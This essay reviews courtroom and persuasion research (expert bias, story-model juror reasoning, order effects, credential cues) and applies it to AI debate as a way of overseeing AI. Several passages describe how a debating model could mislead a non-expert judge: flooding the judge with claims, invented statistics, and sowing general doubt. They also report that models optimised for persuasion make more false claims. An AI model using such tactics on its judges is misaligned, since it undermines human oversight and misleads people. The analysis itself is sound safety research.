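Professional training does not prevent experts from favouring the side that hired them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment instruments. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of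 the defence experts.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that opposing experts' scores on one of the instruments, a checklist for psychopathy, differed by about three points on average, and that nearly a third of the pairs differed by more than six. Experts usually agree to within a few points, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*. Not every expert showed the bias, but most opposing pairs differed by more than chance could explain.

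The experts may well have believed their own scores. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of advocacy, argues that representing one side in a dispute shifts people's beliefs and their reading of the evidence towards that side. Even if two such experts erred by equal amounts in opposite directions, the decision-maker would still see more disagreement than the file justifies.

*Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), however, reports laboratory experiments in which competition between experts helped people make better decisions, contrary to what critics of the adversarial system would expect. How well lay people can judge expert testimony is a separate question.

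### When does each procedure find the truth?

Michael Block and colleagues (2000) ran an experiment in which, unlike in the 1972 study, one party ought to win. They called this party Mr Right and the opponent, who held a damaging secret, Mr Wrong. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the investigation and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and the parties were only witnesses.

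When Mr Right knew nothing about Mr Wrong's secret, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more of the hidden information and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr Right had a clue to what the secret was, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

This finding is about missing information, since the referees had no planted bias to overcome. It suggests that opponents are most useful when they know roughly where to look. Two copies of the same AI system will often know this, because each can guess what the other is leaving out. The exception is the kind of argument described earlier, whose flaw the honest debater cannot locate.

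The procedures also differed when the secret was never revealed. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that adversarial decision-makers were more inclined than inquisitorial ones to divide the money at stake equally. In a later analysis of some of the same data, also described by Guerra and colleagues, inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these cases. The judge of an AI debate usually cannot choose an equal split, so the same indecision would probably lead to a guess.

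### Frankel's objection

Marvin Frankel, an American federal judge, argued in 1975 that the adversarial system's trouble begins with the advocate's job, which is to win, with any truth that emerges being incidental. In a remark that Damaska quotes, he called cross-examination a weapon "equally lethal for heroes and villains", meaning it can discredit an honest witness as easily as a liar. Frankel wanted to keep the adversarial system but give lawyers a stronger duty to the truth, including a duty to disclose important evidence that hurt their own side.

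Much as Frankel would have predicted, the law students of 1973 who worked for a client withheld nearly everything unfavourable. But when the evidence was balanced, their omissions cancelled out and the trial judge still heard a balanced case. The risk of a slanted case is greater when one side is stronger. In the theoretical model of legal settlements in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025), the adversarial system does better when the parties are equal. The inquisitorial system does better once one party has more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, because the trial judge can limit how far that party slants the information.

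One reply to Frankel comes from *A Theory of Trial Advocacy*, in which Markus, an appeals judge, argues that an investigating tribunal becomes an advocate itself once it prefers one answer, selecting and interpreting evidence to support it. Fuller had the same worry, and the 1972 result gives it some support. Markus also thinks that neutral investigators have weaker motives to investigate well. The 1973 experiment only partly supports this, because the court-centred lawyers searched less hard than partisans who were losing but about as hard as other partisans.

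Other defenders justify the adversarial system on grounds other than accuracy. Freedman (1998) argues in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* that an essential function of the system is to maintain a free society in which individual rights are central, and that the right to a lawyer is the most precious of these rights. Many people also seem to value the procedure for its fairness. Diamond and Zeisel note that students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial version when Thibaut and Walker let them choose. A defendant facing prison may reasonably want a partisan lawyer even if a neutral inquiry would make fewer mistakes. The patient asking about ibuprofen has no comparable reason to prefer debate, so for her the method has to be justified by the accuracy of its answers.

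## How do jurors choose between two opposing accounts?

In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it. Jurors could hardly follow the additive model described earlier, in which a judge weighs each piece of evidence separately and adds up the results, because they hear about events out of order from witnesses who mostly saw only part of what happened, and a single statement often means little until they have heard several others. If Pennington and Hastie are right, an advocate can win votes without finding new facts, by making the existing facts easier to arrange into a story.

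### The story model

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) divide a juror's decision into three stages. In the first, the juror builds a story with the parts people expect in any account of human action, such as a triggering event, a goal, and actions with consequences. Testimony supplies some of these parts, and the juror infers the rest from what usually happens in similar situations.

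Next, the juror learns what the possible verdicts mean, usually from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Each verdict has requirements for who acted, how, in what circumstances and in what state of mind. Finally, the juror looks for the verdict that best matches the story. In a self-defence case, this may mean deciding whether a man who was "pinned against a wall" counts as "unable to escape". If the story does not meet every requirement for a conviction beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

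Jurors seem to disagree because they build different stories of what happened. When Pennington and Hastie interviewed people about a case, those who chose different verdicts had built different stories but understood the verdict options in much the same way. In a later memory test, people tended to say they recognised sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including some they had never encountered.

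In the model, how sure a juror feels depends on "certainty principles". *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) illustrates them with the trial of Simpson, a former American football star whom a jury acquitted of murdering his ex-wife and another man.

- Coverage is how much of the evidence a story accounts for.
- Coherence combines consistency (the story doesn't contradict itself or evidence the juror believes), plausibility (it fits what the juror knows about the world) and completeness (no major part, such as a motive, is missing).
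- Uniqueness is the absence of a coherent rival. A juror who sees two coherent stories should be less sure of either.

The prosecution told a chronological story in which Simpson, a violent ex-husband, drove to the victim's home, killed two people, and rushed back to catch a flight, leaving traces of blood along the way. One of the defence's stories attributed the same bloodstains to detectives who had decided too early that he was guilty and planted blood to secure a conviction. Whether a juror found this plausible depended on what they already believed about the police. Hastie and Pennington use such differences in background to explain why jurors of different races tended to see the case differently, but they offer this as an interpretation after the fact, since they knew little about the individual jurors.

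Jurors' existing biases enter their stories through their judgments of what is plausible. A false belief about how police officers behave affects a juror's story in the same way as a true one, and the juror cannot tell by introspection whether the belief is true.

### The same facts in a different order

The memory test did not rule out that people choose a verdict first and then make up a story to justify it. To find out whether stories influence verdicts, Pennington and Hastie ran an experiment, published in full in 1988. They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

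Only the order of the sentences within each side's case varied. In story order, they followed the sequence of the original events. In witness order, they followed the sequence in which witnesses had testified at the real trial. The percentages of students who voted guilty were:

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

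Each side did much better when only its evidence was in story order. The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when that side was the prosecution than when it was the defense, although every student heard the same hundred sentences. When both sides used the same order, the conviction rate was about 60% whichever order it was, much as the additive model predicts when both advocates' rhetoric is equally persuasive.

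An advocate with the weaker case should therefore tell a story, which helps most if the opponent doesn't tell one. When the prosecution's evidence was in witness order, putting the defence's evidence in story order cut convictions from 63% to 31%. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order too, the rate was 59%, so an opponent who also tells a story can remove most of the advantage. The advocate can also try to break up the opponent's story. Hastie and Pennington note that Simpson's prosecutors committed early to a detailed account of the police investigation, which let the defence find many small inconsistencies in it. The experiment on evidence order never varied the facts, so it doesn't show how far a good story could make up for much worse evidence.

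Part of the effect may be better comprehension, since events are easier to follow in sequence, and that would be a benefit if it led to more accurate verdicts. However, most students voted to convict under one order of presentation and most voted to acquit under another, and both majorities cannot have been right. At least some of these errors count as induced under the test proposed earlier, because they appear under only one order.

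One result fits the model poorly. Students who heard both sides in story order should have been less certain, because they had two coherent stories to choose from, but they were more confident than the other students. Pennington and Hastie take this as a sign that the strength of the rival story matters, but concede that they had not predicted it. In an AI debate, where both sides can tell a polished story, a judge's confidence may be weak evidence that the debate has settled the question.

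Jurors also differ in how many stories they consider. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes some jurors who select evidence to build a single story and ignore whatever doesn't fit, and others who compare several theories with the evidence. The single-story jurors tended to choose more extreme verdicts and felt very certain of them. Such jurors may never seriously consider the second story that an opposing advocate supplies.

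### How a leaning changes the evidence

The evidence shapes the story, but Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that the story also shapes how people judge the evidence. They asked students to decide a fictional lawsuit between a software company and an investor who had criticised it online shortly before it went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the investor acted out of spite and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

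Before the students knew about the lawsuit, they rated similar claims in unrelated contexts. Holyoak and Simon converted the answers to a scale from −5 to +5, with positive numbers favouring the company. Students who would later side with the company averaged 0.37 and those who would side with the investor averaged −0.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. The students split almost evenly, 26 to 22, yet three quarters gave one of the two highest confidence ratings.

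This movement of opinions about the evidence towards the verdict is called a coherence shift. Some of it could be reasonable. If the investor acted out of spite, for instance, his criticism is more likely to have been unfounded. But the resemblance between the Internet and a newspaper has nothing to do with his motives, yet the correlation between students' views on these two points rose from 0.03 to 0.47.

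To find out whether the shift happens before the decision or justifies it afterwards, Holyoak and Simon told some students to wait for another judge's ruling before giving a verdict. While they waited, the students stated a tentative leaning and rated the arguments. Their ratings had already moved about as far as they would after the verdict. This does not quite settle the timing, because stating even a tentative leaning might have prompted the shift. However, 6 of the 30 students, whom the main analysis left out, later changed sides, so a leaning was not yet a firm decision.

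A small difference in people's initial views can affect how they judge the whole case. The only initial question that clearly predicted the verdict was whether the law should regulate communication over the Internet. Students who favoured regulation tended to side with the company, and by the end they also agreed with it more on the other points. A debater could deliberately produce the same effect. Simon et al. (2004) describe a further experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which giving students different information about one point changed their views on all the others, even unrelated ones.

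A debater who wins one point may therefore get credit for several. In the additive model, a piece of evidence counts once, but a judge whose opinions shift in this way counts it again each time it makes another argument look better. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that this process inflates the support for whichever decision a person reaches, and that legal procedures produce systematic errors by ignoring it. The shifts are reversible. In the experiments described in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, people who changed their preferred verdict also changed their view of the facts to match. An opponent may therefore still win the judge back, but the finding also suggests that a judge's account of why the evidence supports a verdict may partly result from the verdict.

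Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo studied how a similar effect develops. In what they call predecisional distortion, a juror reads each new piece of evidence as favouring the side the juror already thinks is ahead. According to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), they gave mock jurors the background to a case and a series of witness statements. After each statement, the jurors marked which side it favoured, which side was ahead and how sure they were that this side would win.

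About 75% of the students and 85% of a group of 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse showed some distortion. The right baseline for these figures is 50%, because about half of each group would presumably have seemed to favour the leading side if their ratings had been pure noise. The distortion grew with the juror's confidence in the leading side. The students showed it even though they had just watched an official video that told them not to form hasty opinions.

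The prospective jurors distorted the evidence about twice as much as the students, possibly because they started with firmer beliefs. Diamond and Zeisel had worried that college students are a poor substitute for adult citizens, and in this case an experiment on students alone would have understated jurors' bias.

### Does the first or the last speaker gain?

If jurors favour whoever is ahead, the first advocate should have an advantage. But an influential model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) often predicts the opposite. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts with a belief and revises it after each piece of evidence:

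C_k = C_{k−1} + w_k [s(e_k) − R]

Here C_k is the degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, after the k-th piece of evidence, and C_{k−1} is the belief just before it. The term s(e_k) is the strength of that evidence, R is a reference point, and w_k is the weight the evidence receives. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the version for judging whether a single claim is true, in which R is zero and strength runs from −1 to +1. Evidence against the claim has a weight equal to the current belief, and evidence for it has a weight of one minus that belief. Equally strong opposing evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while supporting evidence raises a weak belief more.

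Suppose a juror starts with a 50% belief in guilt, and the prosecution and defence have equally strong evidence, worth +0.6 and −0.6.

| Order | Start | After the first side | After the second side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution first | 50% | 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 80% | 80 − 0.8 × 60 = 32% |
| Defence first | 50% | 50 − 0.5 × 60 = 20% | 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68% |

The last speaker wins both times, although someone who followed Bayes' rule and gave the two sides equal weight would end at 50% in either order. The two outcomes differ by 36 percentage points. Under this formula, the gap always equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6, whatever the juror believed at the start. If each side's evidence had a strength of only 0.2, the gap would be 4 points. Making both advocates more persuasive would therefore make the order matter more.

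The formula predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) derives the same prediction from the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments in which recency appeared when the evidence conflicted, grew as the pieces of evidence differed more in value, and persisted even after people were trained in the task.

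Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, explain that Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy when a task is short and simple and people give one judgment at the end, but recency when they update their judgment after each item. In a complex task, such as a legal case, the model predicts recency either way, because people who cannot hold all the evidence in mind fall back on updating their judgment item by item.

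Mock trials only partly support this. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, based loosely on a real British murder case. Those who judged guilt after every piece put its probability at 67% on average when the prosecution went last, and 48% when the defence did. The order made no significant difference among those who read each side's evidence as a set before judging it. Nor did it in a second study, where people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set.

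Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see the evidence as a whole may build a story, so it matters less which side spoke first. This is compatible with the 1988 experiment, which changed the order of events within each side's case but always put the prosecution first. Their result could also explain why later evidence had more influence in the 1972 brawl experiment, where students gave opinions partway through. But only 78 people in Qiao and Lagnado's study judged the evidence in sets, so it could have missed a modest order effect.

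Other results are mixed. *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (D. C. Pennington, 1982) tested the claim that recency pervades criminal trials and found primacy instead. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt, and the most damaging parts of their testimony, came first. Qiao and Lagnado list several other experiments that found recency, including some in which people judged only at the end.

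Courts do not agree on who should speak last either. Qiao and Lagnado point out that the defence may speak last in the UK, while the government gives a final rebuttal in US federal trials. The safest conclusion for debate is that order can matter a great deal, but nobody can yet predict from theory alone whether it will favour the first or the last speaker. Asking a judge to record a belief after every speech may itself favour the last speaker. Carlson and Russo also advise jurors to put off any overall judgment for as long as possible, but their reason is that favouring one side early can bias how jurors interpret the rest of the evidence.

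### Are trial judges any better?

An AI developer might choose judges with professional training to avoid these problems, but *Legal Reasoning* describes a long-running dispute about whether such training helps. The traditional view is that trial judges reason systematically, in a way that only legally trained people can. The Legal Realists replied that trial judges reach conclusions first, justify them afterwards, and make the same mistakes as everyone else.

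In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 US federal magistrate judges short written cases designed to produce five common errors. In the anchoring case, the trial judges had to set damages for a seriously injured plaintiff. Some first ruled on a motion to dismiss the lawsuit on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The injuries made this claim implausible, but it still introduced a low number. Trial judges who had not seen the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000, while those who had awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less.

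The trial judges also showed hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome seem to have been predictable, and most of them rated themselves as better than their colleagues at avoiding reversal on appeal. They were prone to framing effects and to judging probability by resemblance, though somewhat less than laypeople. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), found that trial judges often could not disregard information they knew was inadmissible, such as an offer made during settlement talks. They were better at disregarding some other kinds, including a confession that the police had obtained improperly.

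This is good evidence that expertise does not remove induced bias, but weaker evidence about trials or debates, because nobody in the anchoring case argued for a higher figure. A plaintiff's lawyer normally would, and the two anchors might then partly cancel out.

### How much does the evidence still decide?

Most of these experiments use evenly balanced cases, because a bias is easiest to detect when the evidence doesn't settle the verdict. Researchers who study real juries argue that the strength of the evidence is still the best predictor of a jury's verdict.

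The classic data come from a University of Chicago project in the 1950s. According to Devine et al. in *Jury Decision Making*, the researchers made audio recordings of real deliberations in a federal court, then turned to experiments with mock juries after the recordings drew strong protest. The project also surveyed trial judges and lawyers. *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, compared the verdicts in 3,576 criminal trials with what each trial judge would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. The jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%.

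That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Trial judges would have convicted in about 83% of the cases and juries did convict in about 67%, so they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their decisions had been unrelated. The actual rate is higher than that, which shows that both responded to something in the case, most likely the evidence. It doesn't show that either was right, because a trial judge and a jury hear the same advocates, and a trick that fooled both would also produce agreement.

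Coherence shifts create another difficulty, because if jurors rate the strength of the evidence after choosing a verdict, their ratings will match the verdict partly because it has influenced them. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2005) addressed this in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a partial repeat of the Chicago study that used ratings from trial judges as well as jurors. Judges and juries agreed about as often as they had half a century earlier. Judges were more likely than juries to convict when the evidence was of middling strength, whether the ratings came from judges or jurors.

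Christy Visher's *Juror Decision Making* (1987), based on interviews with people who had served on juries in sexual assault trials, also found that evidence mattered considerably more than the characteristics of the victim or the defendant. But an earlier analysis of such trials, by Barbara Reskin and Visher (1986), found that those characteristics influenced jurors mainly when the evidence was weak. Kalven and Zeisel had suggested this in their "liberation hypothesis", which holds that doubt about the evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments.

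The reply is therefore correct for most trials, but it is less reassuring about debate. Opposing advocates can make a clear case look closer than it is, as the partisan law students did in the 1973 experiment. If AI debaters do the same, more questions will look close enough for a judge's biases to decide the outcome.

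## What sways judges who lack expertise?

Jurors can judge a story about a tavern brawl by what they already know about how fights start, but they have no such knowledge to draw on when two toxicologists disagree. In 1901 the American jurist Learned Hand asked how a jury could choose between two experts, when courts call experts only because jurors lack their knowledge. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes this as a troubling paradox, and the judge of an AI debate faces it too.

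### Two routes to persuasion

According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, persuasion can take two routes. People on the central route think carefully about the arguments, while those on the peripheral route rely on a cue, such as the speaker's reputation or charm. People take the central route only if they are motivated and able to think about the issue. Ability includes having the knowledge and time to do so.

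Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model draws almost the same distinction, between systematic scrutiny and simple rules like "experts are usually right". According to *Individual versus group decision making*, the main difference is that people take one route or the other in Petty and Cacioppo's model, but can take both at once in Chaiken's. In her model, a patient could follow the pharmacology and still lean towards the adviser with the better title.

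Chaiken (1980) varied how many arguments a speaker gave and how likeable the speaker was. People who felt involved in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and likeability made no difference. People who felt uninvolved were swayed by likeability but not by the number of arguments. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) objected that the number of arguments could itself be a cue, since someone who ignored the content would still notice that six arguments are more than two.

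They therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. At the University of Missouri, 145 students heard a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong version cited evidence such as rising test scores at universities with the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. Some students learned that the exam might start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years. The report behind the recording came either from a high-school class or from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

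The students' average attitudes to the exam, in standard deviations from the overall mean, were:

| Start of exam and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, high-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments had an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations and the better source about 0.1. For students who would have left long before the exam, the arguments had an effect of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7.

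The Missouri experiment varied the students' motivation but not their ability, since all of them could understand the case for an exam. A debate judge is more likely to lack ability than motivation. A patient with a sore back has good reason to think hard about ibuprofen, and a developer can pay other judges to think hard about the questions they are given.

### When jurors cannot follow the testimony

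Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested how motivated people judge an argument they cannot follow. They showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial in which a man claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company he was suing.

The biochemist either spoke plainly, about liver disease and cancer in rats, or used terms like "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions to contain equivalent information. He also had either a distinguished career or a modest one. The company's expert was always distinguished and always hard to follow. The jurors' average estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the illness were:

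| Biochemist's credentials | Technical testimony | Plain testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished | 96% | 53% |
| Modest | 49% | 70% |

Better credentials raised the estimate by 47 percentage points when the testimony was technical. When it was plain, the expert with weaker credentials did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The verdicts are weaker evidence than the probability estimates. About 11 of 12 jurors sided with the distinguished technical expert and 10 of 16 with the modest one. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this gap, but those counts give about 0.09 even on a one-sided test. The case for the effect rests mainly on the probability estimates, which come from a small sample.

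The design is unusually relevant to debate because the jurors also heard an equally eminent expert on the other side. They still relied on credentials, although neither expert was cross-examined. The jurors had been listening, since they averaged 7.3 out of 10 on a true-or-false test of the testimony, where guessing would give 5.

Credentials can be a reasonable guide. If distinguished scientists are right more often than obscure ones, a distinguished career is evidence, and a cue can serve as an argument. In the additive model, part of the cue's effect would then belong under e, the evidence, rather than under rhetorical pull. But moving from 49% to 96% is the right response to evidence roughly 25 times as likely to turn up if PCBs caused the cancer as if they did not, and a longer list of publications can hardly be evidence that strong.

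Other cues have less to do with being right. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* reports that people find a dislikeable expert's evidence less persuasive. Confidence may help a little. In a 2024 experiment by Løhre and colleagues, expressing certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations, while the effect for non-experts was 0.10 and not significant. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* lists the experiment in a database of replications.

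### Does an opposing expert expose bad science?

In principle, an opponent could point out flaws in a study that jurors can't spot themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see such flaws.

An opposing expert can make jurors better at telling good science from bad, or just more suspicious of all of it. Suppose jurors accept sound testimony 80% of the time and flawed testimony 60% of the time. If hearing an opposing expert lowers only the second rate, to 40%, the jurors have become better at telling the two apart. If it lowers both rates by 20 points, to 60% and 40%, they have only become more suspicious.

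One experiment with a written trial found the second pattern. The researchers varied the quality of a defence expert's research and whether a prosecution expert replied. Jurors who read a reply became sceptical of expert testimony in general and convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. Replies that addressed the research methods had the same effect as those that didn't.

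In a more encouraging experiment, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault trial with invalid testimony about matching hairs. Jurors acquitted more often when a defence expert explained the method's limits, but the trial judge's instructions had no effect on verdicts. This gives some support to using opposing experts, but the verdicts alone cannot show that jurors learned to recognise bad science. Because the hair testimony was invalid, general suspicion would also have produced more acquittals.

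Suspicion of partisan speakers may have protected the biased students in the 1972 brawl experiment. With scientific evidence, the same suspicion has a drawback, because a debater with a false answer may only need to make the judge doubt both sides.

### Claims that feel true

Fluency, or ease of processing, can also make a claim seem more credible. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students, in three sessions two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session, including the false ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated it at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to make a typical repeated statement seem truer than about two-thirds of new ones. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*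 (2025) reports that repetition also raises the credibility of the source.

How a statement looks or sounds can also affect whether people believe it. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) found that people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the text made it easy to read. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated unfamiliar rhyming sayings, like "woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions that did not rhyme, like "woes unite enemies". The advantage shrank when the researchers asked people to separate what a saying claimed from how it sounded.

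These experiments mostly used statements with no argument for or against them, so the effects could be smaller in a debate. Still, repetition poses a problem for an honest debater, who may have to repeat a false claim to refute it.

In the PCB trial, jargon raised the estimate from 53% to 96% when the expert was distinguished, the opposite of what fluency would predict. Jargon may have backfired for the modest expert, whose figure was 49% with it and 70% without, but that difference was not significant. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors may have treated impressive language as a further sign of expertise, though they don't regard this as a complete explanation.

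### How well have the two routes held up?

Attempts to repeat the classic experiments have had mixed results. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) tested the prediction that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Strong arguments persuaded the 2,365 participants more than weak ones, but FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records that the size of this difference did not reliably depend on how much participants enjoyed thinking.

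Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had not met the conditions their theory requires, and a revised version by Luttrell, Petty and Xu found the predicted pattern. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then ran the revised version with 1,219 people in nine places. They found a much weaker pattern, which accounted for about 2.4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the earlier one.

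*Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, a replication by Kerr, Schultz and colleagues of a 1983 experiment on razor advertisements, reproduced only 3 of 27 findings across Australia, Britain and the United States. However, only 36% of the American and Australian participants recognised the celebrities in the advertisements, compared with 94% in the original, and neither group found the strong arguments more persuasive than the weak ones. In Britain, where participants did see a difference between the arguments, the strong ones produced a better attitude to the razor. The low count is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. Kerr and colleagues also cite a more worrying concern from a 1989 meta-analysis by Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly, that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo could obtain the predicted results.

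The definition of a strong argument is also a problem. Petty and Cacioppo chose strong arguments by checking that they prompted favourable thoughts in people who considered them carefully. Daniel O'Keefe objected that arguments chosen this way are persuasive to careful thinkers by definition, so finding that they persuade such people is uninformative.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) tested the exam arguments against an independent checklist, with questions such as whether something else could explain the evidence. The strong arguments also did better by this standard, with about 3% of the answers about them unfavourable, compared with 25% for the weak ones.

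That means the materials are not purely circular, but it doesn't show that careful readers were judging logic. In an earlier experiment by Areni and Lutz, participants noticed that the strong arguments promised more desirable results but did not notice that the evidence for those results was better. According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020), some "weak" arguments in this literature describe consequences that people don't want, so they are arguments for the other side. A student who rejects an exam because it will make students anxious has understood the argument but has not had to detect a bad inference, which judges of AI debates will have to do many times.

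### Does more substance mean more truth?

If people respond to evidence, a persuader has a reason to supply it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that evidence is accurate. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers used an AI system, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

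Telling a model to use facts and evidence changed opinions more than telling it to use stories, moral appeals or several other techniques. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further gain of about 0.3 points.

About 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, and 78% when it was given other instructions. Models in the most persuasive set-ups made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all set-ups was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive set-ups therefore produced about three times as many true claims per conversation as the average, and about seven times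 as many false ones.

One of the methods resembles training a debater on judges' verdicts. At every turn, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it expected to be most persuasive. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, a small drop, although nobody had asked the models to be less accurate.

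The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing many claims. This is moderately good news for debate, because if lying itself brings little benefit, a debater might stop lying once an opponent starts to punish it.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

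Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, as the correlation between the share of false claims and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied was 0.05. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

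These are correlations, and slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. They also can't say whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims raise the odds of hitting on one the listener likes, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a good case. Petty and colleagues kept the last possibility out of their experiment by fixing the number of arguments at eight.

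In both studies, no opponent was there to challenge false claims. In a debate, the other side can attack any false claim, which should make debaters more careful. But seven false claims among 22 are a lot to refute in a few turns, and an honest debater who spends every turn on them has no room to make a case. The results do not show which effect would be larger.

### What remains for a judge who cannot check

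Knowing more about an issue only modestly reduced AI's advantage over human persuaders. In the 2026 study, that advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

A judge on the peripheral route needs some difference between the debaters to base a decision on. Two copies of the same model have the same credentials, so the judge can't choose between them using the cue that swayed the PCB jurors. The copies still differ in the number of claims they make, their confidence and their wording, but these are probably poorer guides to the truth than a scientist's record.

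On the central route, a judge who lacks expertise can check whether an argument is coherent, but not whether its premises are true. An invented statistic that fits the conclusion will look like a strong argument. Thinking harder about it may only make it more convincing, so motivating a judge who can't check the facts could help a careful liar.

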